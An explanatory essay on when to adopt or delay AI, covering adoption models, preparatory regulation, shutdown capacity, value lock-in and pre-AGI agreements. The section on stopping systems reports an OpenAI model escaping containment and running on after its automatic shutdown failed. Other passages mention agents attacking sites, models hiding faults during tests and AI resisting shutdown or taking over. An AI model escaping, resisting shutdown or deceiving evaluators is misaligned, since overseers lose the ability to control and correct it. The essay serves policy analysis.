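| Years | Probability that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using the new technology if it grows by 2.6% | Sectors using it if it grows by 3.8% |
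|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption accelerates because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of disaster. When that probability halves, society can adopt the technology in sectors where a disaster would do roughly twice as much damage, so each halving admits more sectors than the one before. The new technology's productivity lead also keeps growing, which makes the risk more worthwhile.

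### Why can faster growth call for slower adoption?

The more promising technology takes longer to spread through the economy, almost 60 years compared with a little over 40 for the less promising one, mainly because the damage grows along with the technology. At 2.6% growth and a 4% discount rate, the discounted total of permanent damage is about 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8% growth, it is 500 times, because the damage grows almost as fast as people discount it.

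Also, most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so people lose only a small share of them by starting a few years later. In the table, the faster technology is slightly ahead after 20 years, because its productivity lead appears sooner, but later falls well behind.

This result depends heavily on how damage grows. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that if the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also favours faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They argue that many of the feared harms of AI do grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks, since a more capable system could deceive more people or break into more computers. It's less obvious for a biased hiring system, which may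 do no more harm when its other abilities improve.

The numbers of years are only illustrations. The model includes only extra output as a benefit, leaving out the lives AI might save, which greatly affected the acceptable risk in Jones's work. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented harmful uses, and that nobody yet has good estimates of the quantities in the model.

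Every quiet year is reassuring on the assumption that the hidden flaw is either there or not from the beginning. But developers keep replacing their AI models with more capable ones, and ten safe years with one generation would be weaker evidence about the next. The probability of disaster might then rise again with each new model, and the speeding-up phase might never come.

Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector, but setting those rates would require very detailed information. A simpler rule would ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors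 until a certain date and let the others use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation in their model, as long as companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

### What if people discover harms only through use?

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans objects to the idea that people learn about AI's harms at the same rate however little they use it. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms appear only when people use the technology. Drug trials and building codes show that testing in advance can work well, but it works less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, might seem harmless in a short trial and still change how a whole society behaves.

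Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the second period equals the share of society that uses it in the first. So if 30% of society uses a harmful technology in the first period, there is a 30% chance of discovering the harm by the second.

The earlier numbers fit this model. Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of being worth 100 in each period and a 20% chance of being worth −300 in each period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The laboratory in the table always discovers the true value by the second period.

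| How people discover harm | Can they undo adoption? | Best adoption in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 72 |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 92 |
| Only through use | No | 69% | 43 |
| Only through use | Yes | 100% | 92 |

Having everyone wait is best only in the first row, which is closest to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. If people can undo adoption, they should use the technology at once, because they expect to gain 20 in the first period and can stop if it turns out to be harmful. If harm appears only through use and adoption is permanent, it is best to adopt the technology in only some places. Adopting it everywhere would teach people the most but leave them with the largest permanent loss if the technology is harmful, while adopting it nowhere would teach them nothing.

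Learning by doing can even justify using a technology that people expect to do harm at first. With a 30% chance of harm, full adoption loses 20 on average in the first period. But if adoption is reversible, people can expect to gain 63 from the second period, because they will continue only if the technology is safe. With these numbers, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. (Gans's January 2024 draft implies a higher limit because of a sign error.)

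If adoption is permanent, a pessimist has less room to experiment. At a 26% chance of harm, nobody should adopt the technology if learning is impossible. If people can learn by using it, the best first step is for about 47% of society to adopt it. At a 30% chance of harm, it is best not to start, even with learning.

### Small trials and speed limits

These results depend on a small trial revealing little. If use in 5% of society were enough to discover the truth, people could run the trial, expand only if it went well and expect about 70, even if adoption were permanent. That is almost as good as learning in a laboratory. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar argument for companies. In its model, a pilot teaches a company things about its own organisation that it couldn't learn by waiting, and leaves it free to abandon the project or adopt a better system later. Rapid progress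 in AI can therefore be a reason to start experiments early but delay commitment.

Regulators may not know whether waiting or use would teach them more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator facing a company that learns both by waiting and by using its technology, and that may not care enough about harm to others. They find that the best rule for a regulator that wants to limit the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the company may scale up its technology and changes as people learn more. The rule is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to know how the company learns or what it wants. But the regulator still has to measure the scale of the technology, and it can't slow down a company outside its control.

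Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble the problems that earlier computers and the internet caused. People can often survive such harms, study them and respond, but nobody could do that after human extinction. Gans therefore has a strong argument against delaying ordinary uses of AI until researchers understand all their effects, but a weak one for releasing a system that might kill everyone.

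### When does AI meet the conditions for waiting?

Whether a deployment is reversible depends on how it happens. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model that it has published for anyone to download. Habits can also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. A takeover by a superintelligence would be the extreme case of irreversibility.

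Being able to shut a system down can make waiting unnecessary. In the first worked example, suppose the harm became apparent during use and the government could shut the system down after losing 30 instead of 300. Deploying now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting to learn the truth. But the shutdown would have to work on the systems that cause the harm, which might include a superintelligence that resisted it.

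The second condition is that people can learn about a model without deploying it. Developers can test a finished model for dangerous abilities before they release it, which is why Bostrom recommends pausing at that stage. But a model may hide its faults during tests, so researchers who want more time for testing need reason to think their tests can detect such deception.

Tests reveal even less about how AI will affect jobs, friendships or elections. Many of these effects are gradual and people can correct some of them, so learning through use is often acceptable. The hardest case is a gradual loss of human control, which might become visible only through widespread use, when it would already be hard to reverse. Neither a long pause nor rapid adoption deals with it well. Gans's compromise, limited use in areas where people can still take back control, seems more suitable.

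The third condition concerns rivals. Bostrom puts a leading developer's lead at only a few months. Once that lead is used up, the chance that a less careful rival deploys first may soon exceed the 46% in the example. A pause of several years would therefore usually need either an agreement that also covers rivals or good evidence that they are further behind.

These conditions support a short delay most strongly when a powerful model already exists, a specific test could reveal whether it is dangerous, and no careless rival is close behind. They give little reason to delay a customer service chatbot that its developer can switch off. They also give little reason to wait until society generally feels ready, because nobody could tell when that point had come.

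### Would the same argument have stopped the industrial revolution?

Critics object that a rule of delaying to keep options open would have blocked most large changes, since most are uncertain and hard to reverse. A cautious government in 1780 could have used the rule to stop steam engines, which would have kept many later generations poor.

But the case for waiting also depends on being able to learn in the meantime. People in 1780 could have learned very little about factory towns or a warming climate by waiting, because those effects came from using the machines. Steam power also spread gradually, so people could watch its effects in one place before it reached another. Their position was closer to that of the government that waits, learns nothing and ends up with 18 instead of 20.

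The objection is stronger against people who keep finding new reasons to wait. In the worked example, waiting is worth 72 to a government that expects to learn the truth in the next period. If it learns nothing in that period but is just as confident about the following one, it will make the same calculation and wait again. A government that is always optimistic about next year's research would never deploy anything. To avoid this, a government could decide beforehand what it wants to find out, which test would show it and when it will stop waiting. After each year in which it learns nothing, it should also lower its estimate of how much it would learn from another.

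Unlike a delay, a permanent ban gives up the option to use a technology after learning that it is safe, just as clearing a forest gives up the option to keep it. Option value therefore counts against a permanent ban. In the example, never deploying is worth 0, less than any other choice. A ban that expires, or that a later government can easily lift, preserves more of the option to use the technology later.

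Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. With AI, society could still choose to deploy a safe superintelligence after a delay, but that would be too late for the people who died in the meantime.

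## How can a government or company keep its options open?

Delay is one way to keep an option open. A government can also let AI development continue while it prepares to step in later. Winter and Bullock call this strategy "radical optionality", and their April 2026 essay is its fullest defence.

They start from four assumptions. First, transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows much about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them. Third, a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Fourth, governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists to start.

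People with forecasts as different as Erdil's and Kokotajlo's could accept the first assumption. Libertarians are more likely to dispute the third. Writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view, since they think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and AI might become as important in war.

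They also oppose strict rules now, because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping, but it targeted the wrong machine, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. The government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. These two examples can't show how often early regulation fails.

### Does preparation cost almost nothing?

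Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would be worth a thousand times its cost.

Jones's figures allow a rough check. On his method, removing a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction is worth $34 billion to Americans. A programme with a 5% chance of achieving this is therefore worth $1.7 billion, which would justify a cost of $1 billion but not $2 billion. For a $1 billion programme with the same chance of success to return a thousand times its cost, success would have to be worth $20 trillion, which means lowering the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. Even with economic and medical gains added, the argument supports generous but limited spending.

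It also assumes that a failed measure only wastes money. If a measure had a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit would be zero whatever it cost. Winter and Bullock accept that governments should be wary of measures that could backfire, and that risk matters much more than the cost.

They also claim that preparation hardly slows innovation. Their best example is a rule that the US government proposed under President Biden, which would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They concede that audits are more of a burden. When announcing the essay, Winter and Bullock also said that some safety measures do hold back innovation, and that they recommend only those that don't.

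The ability to stop a dangerous system is more expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Governments can therefore gather information and hire experts with little harm to innovation, but companies may have to give up some speed to make their systems easier to stop.

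### What each measure makes possible

Transparency rules make companies publish information, while reporting rules make them give it to a government agency. Outside researchers can check what a company publishes, but an agency can receive trade secrets and security details that would be unsafe to publish. Both kinds of rule let a government respond to problems it would otherwise miss. An agency that starts collecting reports now can learn how to store and interpret them before an emergency.

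Employees may know about a danger that their company hasn't reported. Laws that protect whistleblowers from dismissal make them more likely to speak up. But many of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous AI system may not break any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal, though it might have done great harm. California's SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer with other duties would not be protected.

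Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. If a government learns from them before release that a model is dangerous, it can ask for a delay or warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Delaying a release achieves little once a foreign government has stolen a copy of the model, so better security at AI companies also preserves options. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss making such security a condition of government contracts, as the US defence department already does for its suppliers.

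All these measures need people who understand AI. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than today's rules require, to have some in reserve. They suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. Pay is an obstacle. Bullock (2026) points out that Meta has offered some researchers packages worth more than $1 billion. Slow hiring procedures also put people off, but governments could speed those up without matching Meta's offers.

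Governments can also write rules that take effect only if something specific happens. For example, a law could require a developer to keep a model off the internet once tests showed that it could break into well-defended computers. Such a law would barely affect companies with weaker models, and legislators wouldn't have to draft it during a crisis.

The table shows where some of these measures stood in April 2026, when Winter and Bullock published their essay, with later dates where given.

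| Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Transparency | California and New York have passed laws. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. |
| Reports to government | The EU's Code of Practice includes them. The US dropped its proposed rule after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. |
| Whistleblower protection | A federal bill would protect people who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law, but Congress had not passed it. EU protection for people who report breaches of its AI Act was due to begin in August 2026. |
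| Evaluations | US and UK agencies test advanced models. A Senate bill to set up a federal testing regime had no serious chance of passing. |
| Outside audits | The White House has given US developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors. |

The transparency laws mostly require companies to publish documents like those they already wrote voluntarily. OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover models under both the Californian and the European law. This supports the claim that such rules cost little to follow, but it also suggests that governments learn less from them than they would from private reports.

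### How a threshold goes out of date

Most AI laws apply only to the most advanced models, so legislators have to define which models those are. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, then among the best reasoning models. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for the model underlying R1 apparently cost less than $6 million. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, it would take four years to fall from $100 million to about $6 million. DeepSeek reached that figure within months of the bill's passage. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall in cost, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the further training that produced R1. Even so, a very capable model could probably have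 fallen outside the law.

To change the figure, California would have had to pass another bill, which could have taken many months. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency write the definition and update it regularly. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 left more to regulators, but legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups. That reassurance has some value, because a founder can plan around a limit of $100 million but not around one that an agency might cut to $5 million next year. A legislature could provide both flexibility and predictability by letting the agency move the threshold within set limits and after fair notice.

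California's current law, SB 53, has a similar weakness. According to TensorFeed, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law would not cover an equally dangerous model that a small company built with a tenth of that computation.

The EU's AI Act is more flexible, since it largely lets a regulator decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". But the Act itself makes models the target of regulation rather than companies, so when a company modifies an existing model, it's often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own legal duties.

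### Can anyone actually stop the system?

A decision to stop a dangerous system is useful only if someone can carry it out in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

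In August, after its agents attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, OpenAI had told staff to pause a training run immediately if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false (Fortune, 2026). If that rule covered the September run, staff should have stopped it about two hours sooner. The company had chosen a sensible trigger, but the mechanism for acting on it didn't work.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI abandoned the training of the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better safeguards. It could do this because the model was still on OpenAI's own computers.

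In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, the models stop. This default is an important change, because when the shutdown failed in September, the model kept running.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. At September's speeds, the alert and its acknowledgement would still take 18 minutes, so even if staff decided immediately, the model would have almost 19 minutes to act. That is much better than nearly three hours, but a fast AI agent can do a lot in 19 minutes. Further improvement would have to come mainly from quicker detection, or from having the system stop in some cases without waiting for a person.

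OpenAI has also proposed stopping earlier in the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, recommends that developers produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Training would then stop by default unless developers had evidence to support continuing.

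OpenAI had tried something similar in the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. Like the small trials in the previous section, this let the company learn before making a larger commitment.

However, a company's ability to stop doesn't give the government the same option. OpenAI chose when to pause and resume training. Anthropic judged in August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). A later president who wanted to stop a dangerous training run would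 need the legal power to order a stop, inspectors who could confirm that the company had obeyed, and working equipment at the company.

### Could governments abuse the power?

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They point to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in which, in their view, the government appears to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in contract talks. Yet those powers include forcing a company to change a dangerous model, which a government might need to do in a real emergency.

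Collecting reports and testing models are harder to abuse, although a government could still make reporting needlessly expensive. Bullock admits he can't promise that nobody will misuse new authority. The essay relies on oversight by Congress and the White House and also suggests banning officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

White House oversight offers little protection if the president is the one abusing the power. A reader's comment in AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, adds that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often acted as the US technology regulator. The president can now fire its members at will, so it may struggle to keep independent experts. This is a reason to spread capacity among several bodies, including state governments and private evaluators, even though they would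 be slower to agree in an emergency.

### What if Congress never acts?

Winter and Bullock want to avoid early rules partly because rules can be difficult to repeal. They make the same point against a 2025 proposal to stop US states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones. In that case, the country would have lost the option of enforcing state AI laws without gaining federal laws to use instead.

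But this also counts against the essay's own plan, because a Congress that passes so few laws may fail to pass the AI regulation for which the government has prepared. An agency with excellent staff but no legal powers could then do little more than describe the danger. Rules with a stated trigger are therefore more important than the essay suggests, since legislators can agree on them in advance. Expiry dates would make early mistakes easier to undo, but with such an inactive Congress, useful rules might expire too.

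### When should a government use its options?

Winter and Bullock say that strict regulation may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't say what evidence would show this or who should judge it. Settling those questions is the harder problem, according to another comment in AI Frontiers.

A simple calculation suggests acting early. Suppose a three-month halt would cost $30 billion and would prevent a disaster that would do $3 trillion of damage. The halt is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 1% likely, so a government that waited until the danger was clear would wait far too long. But if it called a halt whenever the risk reached 1%, about 99 halts in 100 would prove unnecessary, and voters might soon lose patience. If legislators published the trigger beforehand, voters could at least see that the government was following a rule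 and not panicking.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach a new threshold. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI leaves open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

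Some harms may build up too gradually to activate a trigger based on a single dramatic event. One critic in AI Frontiers imagines AI ranking a job applicant 47th instead of 12th, or charging a borrower 0.4% more. Nobody would sue over one such decision, but millions of them could change a society. Regulators would therefore also have to measure gradual changes, for example by regularly sampling hiring and lending decisions.

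### Does the strategy mainly suit the industry?

The strategy spares companies strict rules for now, and in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, the interviewer asks Bullock whom this benefits. Elsewhere, Bullock argues that preparation would also help companies, because without it a sudden public demand for regulation would lead to clumsy rules.

A policy can be right even if industry supports it. Several leading companies have asked for audits, and none of those covered by Biden's reporting rule objected to its basic idea. The danger is that companies will accept the cheap first stage and then fight the second. By then they may be much richer and have more influence over Congress, so postponing regulation could make it harder to regulate later. Their attitude to binding triggers is therefore a better test of their sincerity than their support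 for more research and testing.

Winter and Bullock don't trust companies to regulate themselves. A group of companies might write better technical standards than a government could, but it couldn't force a reckless member to follow them. Even under the best-known proposals for private regulators, a competent government office would have to license and supervise those regulators.

The essay also argues that people who want much stricter rules can support better evaluations and hiring now while they campaign for a ban, since an enforceable ban would need inspectors too. This argument is persuasive as long as the modest measures don't use up the political support for stronger ones.

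### Will the capacity arrive in time?

If governments need years to prepare, they may already be too late, but that is a reason to start sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years and a government needs four years to get ready. If it starts now, it has a 60% chance of being ready in time. If it waits two years, the chance falls to 40%. Even if it starts now, it has a 40% chance of not being ready, so it can't rely on preparation alone. If Kokotajlo is right and superintelligence arrives in 2027, almost none of the new capacity will exist.

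A critic in AI Frontiers objects that most of these measures, such as whistleblower reports and court-awarded damages, work only after something has gone wrong. The critic would rather build AI systems that can't take unauthorised actions. The critic undervalues evaluations, which can reveal a danger before a model's release. But OpenAI's model escaped during training, so a test just before release would have come too late.

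Governments could partly address this problem by starting with the quickest measures. Requiring a handful of companies to report serious incidents takes far fewer staff than running a national testing agency. Regular drills, in which inspectors time how long a company takes to halt a training run, would also take less preparation. Such drills might have exposed the faulty shutdown at OpenAI before a model escaped.

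## Should lasting commitments be made before the uncertainty lifts?

Expiry dates and flexible rules keep options open only if later governments can still change course. They usually can, because voters replace parties, rulers die, and states conquer or outgrow one another. Advanced AI could weaken all these sources of change, so a choice made in the next few decades might last far longer than any constitution has.

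### How could AI make a choice last?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes several ways to make a commitment last. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to keep its constitution forever. It could train an AI to enforce the constitution, give the AI authority over police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places so that no attack could destroy them all. AI systems may change as they learn, so the government would also keep the original and use it to check that later versions still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares consulting the original to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

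Longer lives could have a similar effect. A ruler who never aged, or who had copied their mind onto computers, could stay in power for centuries. Even mortal rulers could pass on their values by designing most of the next generation, which might be mostly AI systems. Such a regime would need little surveillance, because its citizens would never want to rebel.

Resources in space could also give someone permanent power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. The Sun alone gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company with a brief technological lead could therefore outgrow all its rivals without a war, as MacAskill warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*.

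Lock-in can also happen without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, this loop increasingly slows changes in values, and a society may find it harder to escape than an individual would. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but serious economic version, in which AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

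A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each decade, their chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 38,000. But if each period is twice as long as the one before and still carries a 10% risk, they have a 48% chance of lasting more than 1,200 years and a 17% chance of lasting more than a million.

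### Do present choices wash out?

Many people doubt that anyone can predictably influence the distant future. If they are right, a criterion that looks centuries ahead gives policymakers nothing to act on. Thorstad (2023) argues in *The scope of longtermism* that long-term effects outweigh all others in only a narrow range of decisions, if any. Harris's *Summary* lists Thorstad's three reasons: the effects of an action may fade quickly, people may be unable to predict the ones that last, and they may be unaware of some of their options.

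The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would change this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members but still change their values. He adds that software can be copied forever but decays as people modify it. He also thinks a single AI is unlikely to improve so suddenly that it takes over the world.

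MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. The disagreement is largely about whether regimes will become more secure over time, as in the second calculation above, or keep facing the same danger every decade. Nobody has tested an institution run by advanced AI, so there is no direct evidence either way. Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century relies partly on lock-in, but he admits in Cold Takes' *weak point in most important century lock in* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

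Some sceptics make an exception for extinction, because its effects clearly last. MacAskill answers that another civilisation might replace humanity. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the distant future must therefore also judge whether humans would do better than their replacements. The same applies to an AI takeover, which would probably leave a growing civilisation of machines. People who think they can judge that civilisation to be worse than a human one can hardly claim that all such judgements are hopeless.

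MacAskill's personal estimate is that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possibilities differ, by about a third. If he is right, most of the variance would remain, but even a small chance of permanent dictatorship would matter. It could also matter to the minister who counts only existing people, because if superintelligence lets those people live for 1,400 years, they might spend most of that time under the regime that wins this century.

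### The long reflection and viatopia

One response is to postpone permanent choices until people understand them better. Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. In his 2022 book, MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this before people made their values permanent or spread to other stars.

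MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. A society that doesn't know its final goal can still benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, just as a teenager with no career in mind can benefit from a good education. MacAskill's provisional list also includes open debate and a wide variety of possible futures, but not a fair division of wealth.

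Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that future is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of a future worth nothing would score 60 and qualify. If the bad futures were worth −50, it would score 40 and fail. A society can therefore keep many futures possible and still not be a viatopia if too many of them are terrible.

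MacAskill thinks a viatopia need not last long, since superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. He also thinks it offers more guidance than solving urgent problems one at a time, which leaves open whether a government should speed AI up or slow it down. But viatopia doesn't settle that question either, because it includes both abundance and safety. One reader doubts that people could agree on which future to aim for, since even the more enlightened can't agree on anything important.

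Hanson's more troubling objection is that an authority strong enough to hold back competition during a long reflection could also impose its own values permanently. MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. Hanson's objection is strong against a world authority that suppresses rivals for centuries, but much weaker against limited rules that expire automatically.

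MacAskill recommends temporary rules for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Countries set up Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States. An AI law could even expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a set number of years, since a few years of very rapid progress might bring decades' worth of change.

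### A deal that is possible only before anyone wins

Waiting can also destroy options. Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some agreements benefit everyone only while nobody knows who will win. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can make a deal before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only one. Both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so 10,000 units are worth four points to them and one unit is worth zero. The gamble is worth two points on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agreed to take 5,000 units each, both would get 50 times that amount.

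The table shows what happens as one side pulls ahead. The last column applies Moorhouse's assumptions to two countries that start with even odds, wait until one becomes the favourite, and then make a deal and divide the gain equally. Each figure in that column is the guaranteed amount that either country, before knowing which will be the favourite, would consider as good as waiting.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Gain left to divide | Value of waiting |
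|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 4,587 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 3,880 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 2,052 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | None | 100 |

Moorhouse proves that the expected gain from a deal can only shrink with time, so the two countries should make one as early as possible. This holds in the model, but a moderate delay may do little harm. Each country loses only about 8% of what an immediate deal offers if they wait until one side is a 90% favourite, but 98% if they wait until one has won. However, a favourite may not agree to divide the gain equally. If it took the whole gain at 90%, the value of waiting would fall to about 158 units. The case for an early deal therefore depends heavily on how hard the eventual favourite would bargain.

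The two countries must also roughly agree on the odds. If each were 95% sure of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, so their demands would add up to more than there is to divide. They must dislike risk too, because a government that valued 10,000 units exactly twice as much as 5,000 would see no advantage in an equal split over an even chance of getting all 10,000.

Individuals could make similar deals about how rich the world will become. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or ten, with equal probability. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does. He promises her 30 units if they turn out rich, and she promises him eight if they turn out poor. The deal raises Annie's average outcome from 55 units to 66. Bob's prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 32 units, and are now worth about 35.

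People may later realize that such a deal was foolish even given what they knew when they made it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much people can trade away, for example to 10% of their claim on future resources, and letting an impartial judge cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start.

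### Who would enforce the deal?

No court could force a superpower to share its gains. Once one country was confident it could take everything, the threat of sanctions or a bad reputation would hardly deter it. Moorhouse thinks the two countries might instead grow at the same pace, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. This would work only if they could detect violations early and no single violation could be decisive, but a country might build the crucial technology in secret.

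AI might make stronger commitments possible. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that it could help develop languages for writing binding commitments, for instance on nuclear disarmament. Moorhouse goes further and imagines a jointly built military force, controlled by AI systems, that would enforce a treaty against either side. This arrangement closely resembles MacAskill's method for making a constitution permanent. Later generations might be unable to change a treaty strong enough to bind a superpower.

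An expiry date would limit this danger but weaken the deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made countries more willing to sign it when they didn't know what Antarctica's resources were worth. But if a treaty on sharing power ended after 20 years, the stronger side could then demand better terms, and both sides might race to become stronger before that date. Temporary commitments are therefore less suitable for such a treaty than for a law on AI rights.

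A better compromise would be to fix the division of power for a long time but leave open how each side uses its share. Moorhouse mentions a similar idea, limiting early deals to ownership. Such a treaty could preserve more choices than it removed, because two independent powers are less likely than one to impose a single set of values on the whole future. It would do less for people outside the two countries, who make up more than three-quarters of humanity, unless they also received a share.

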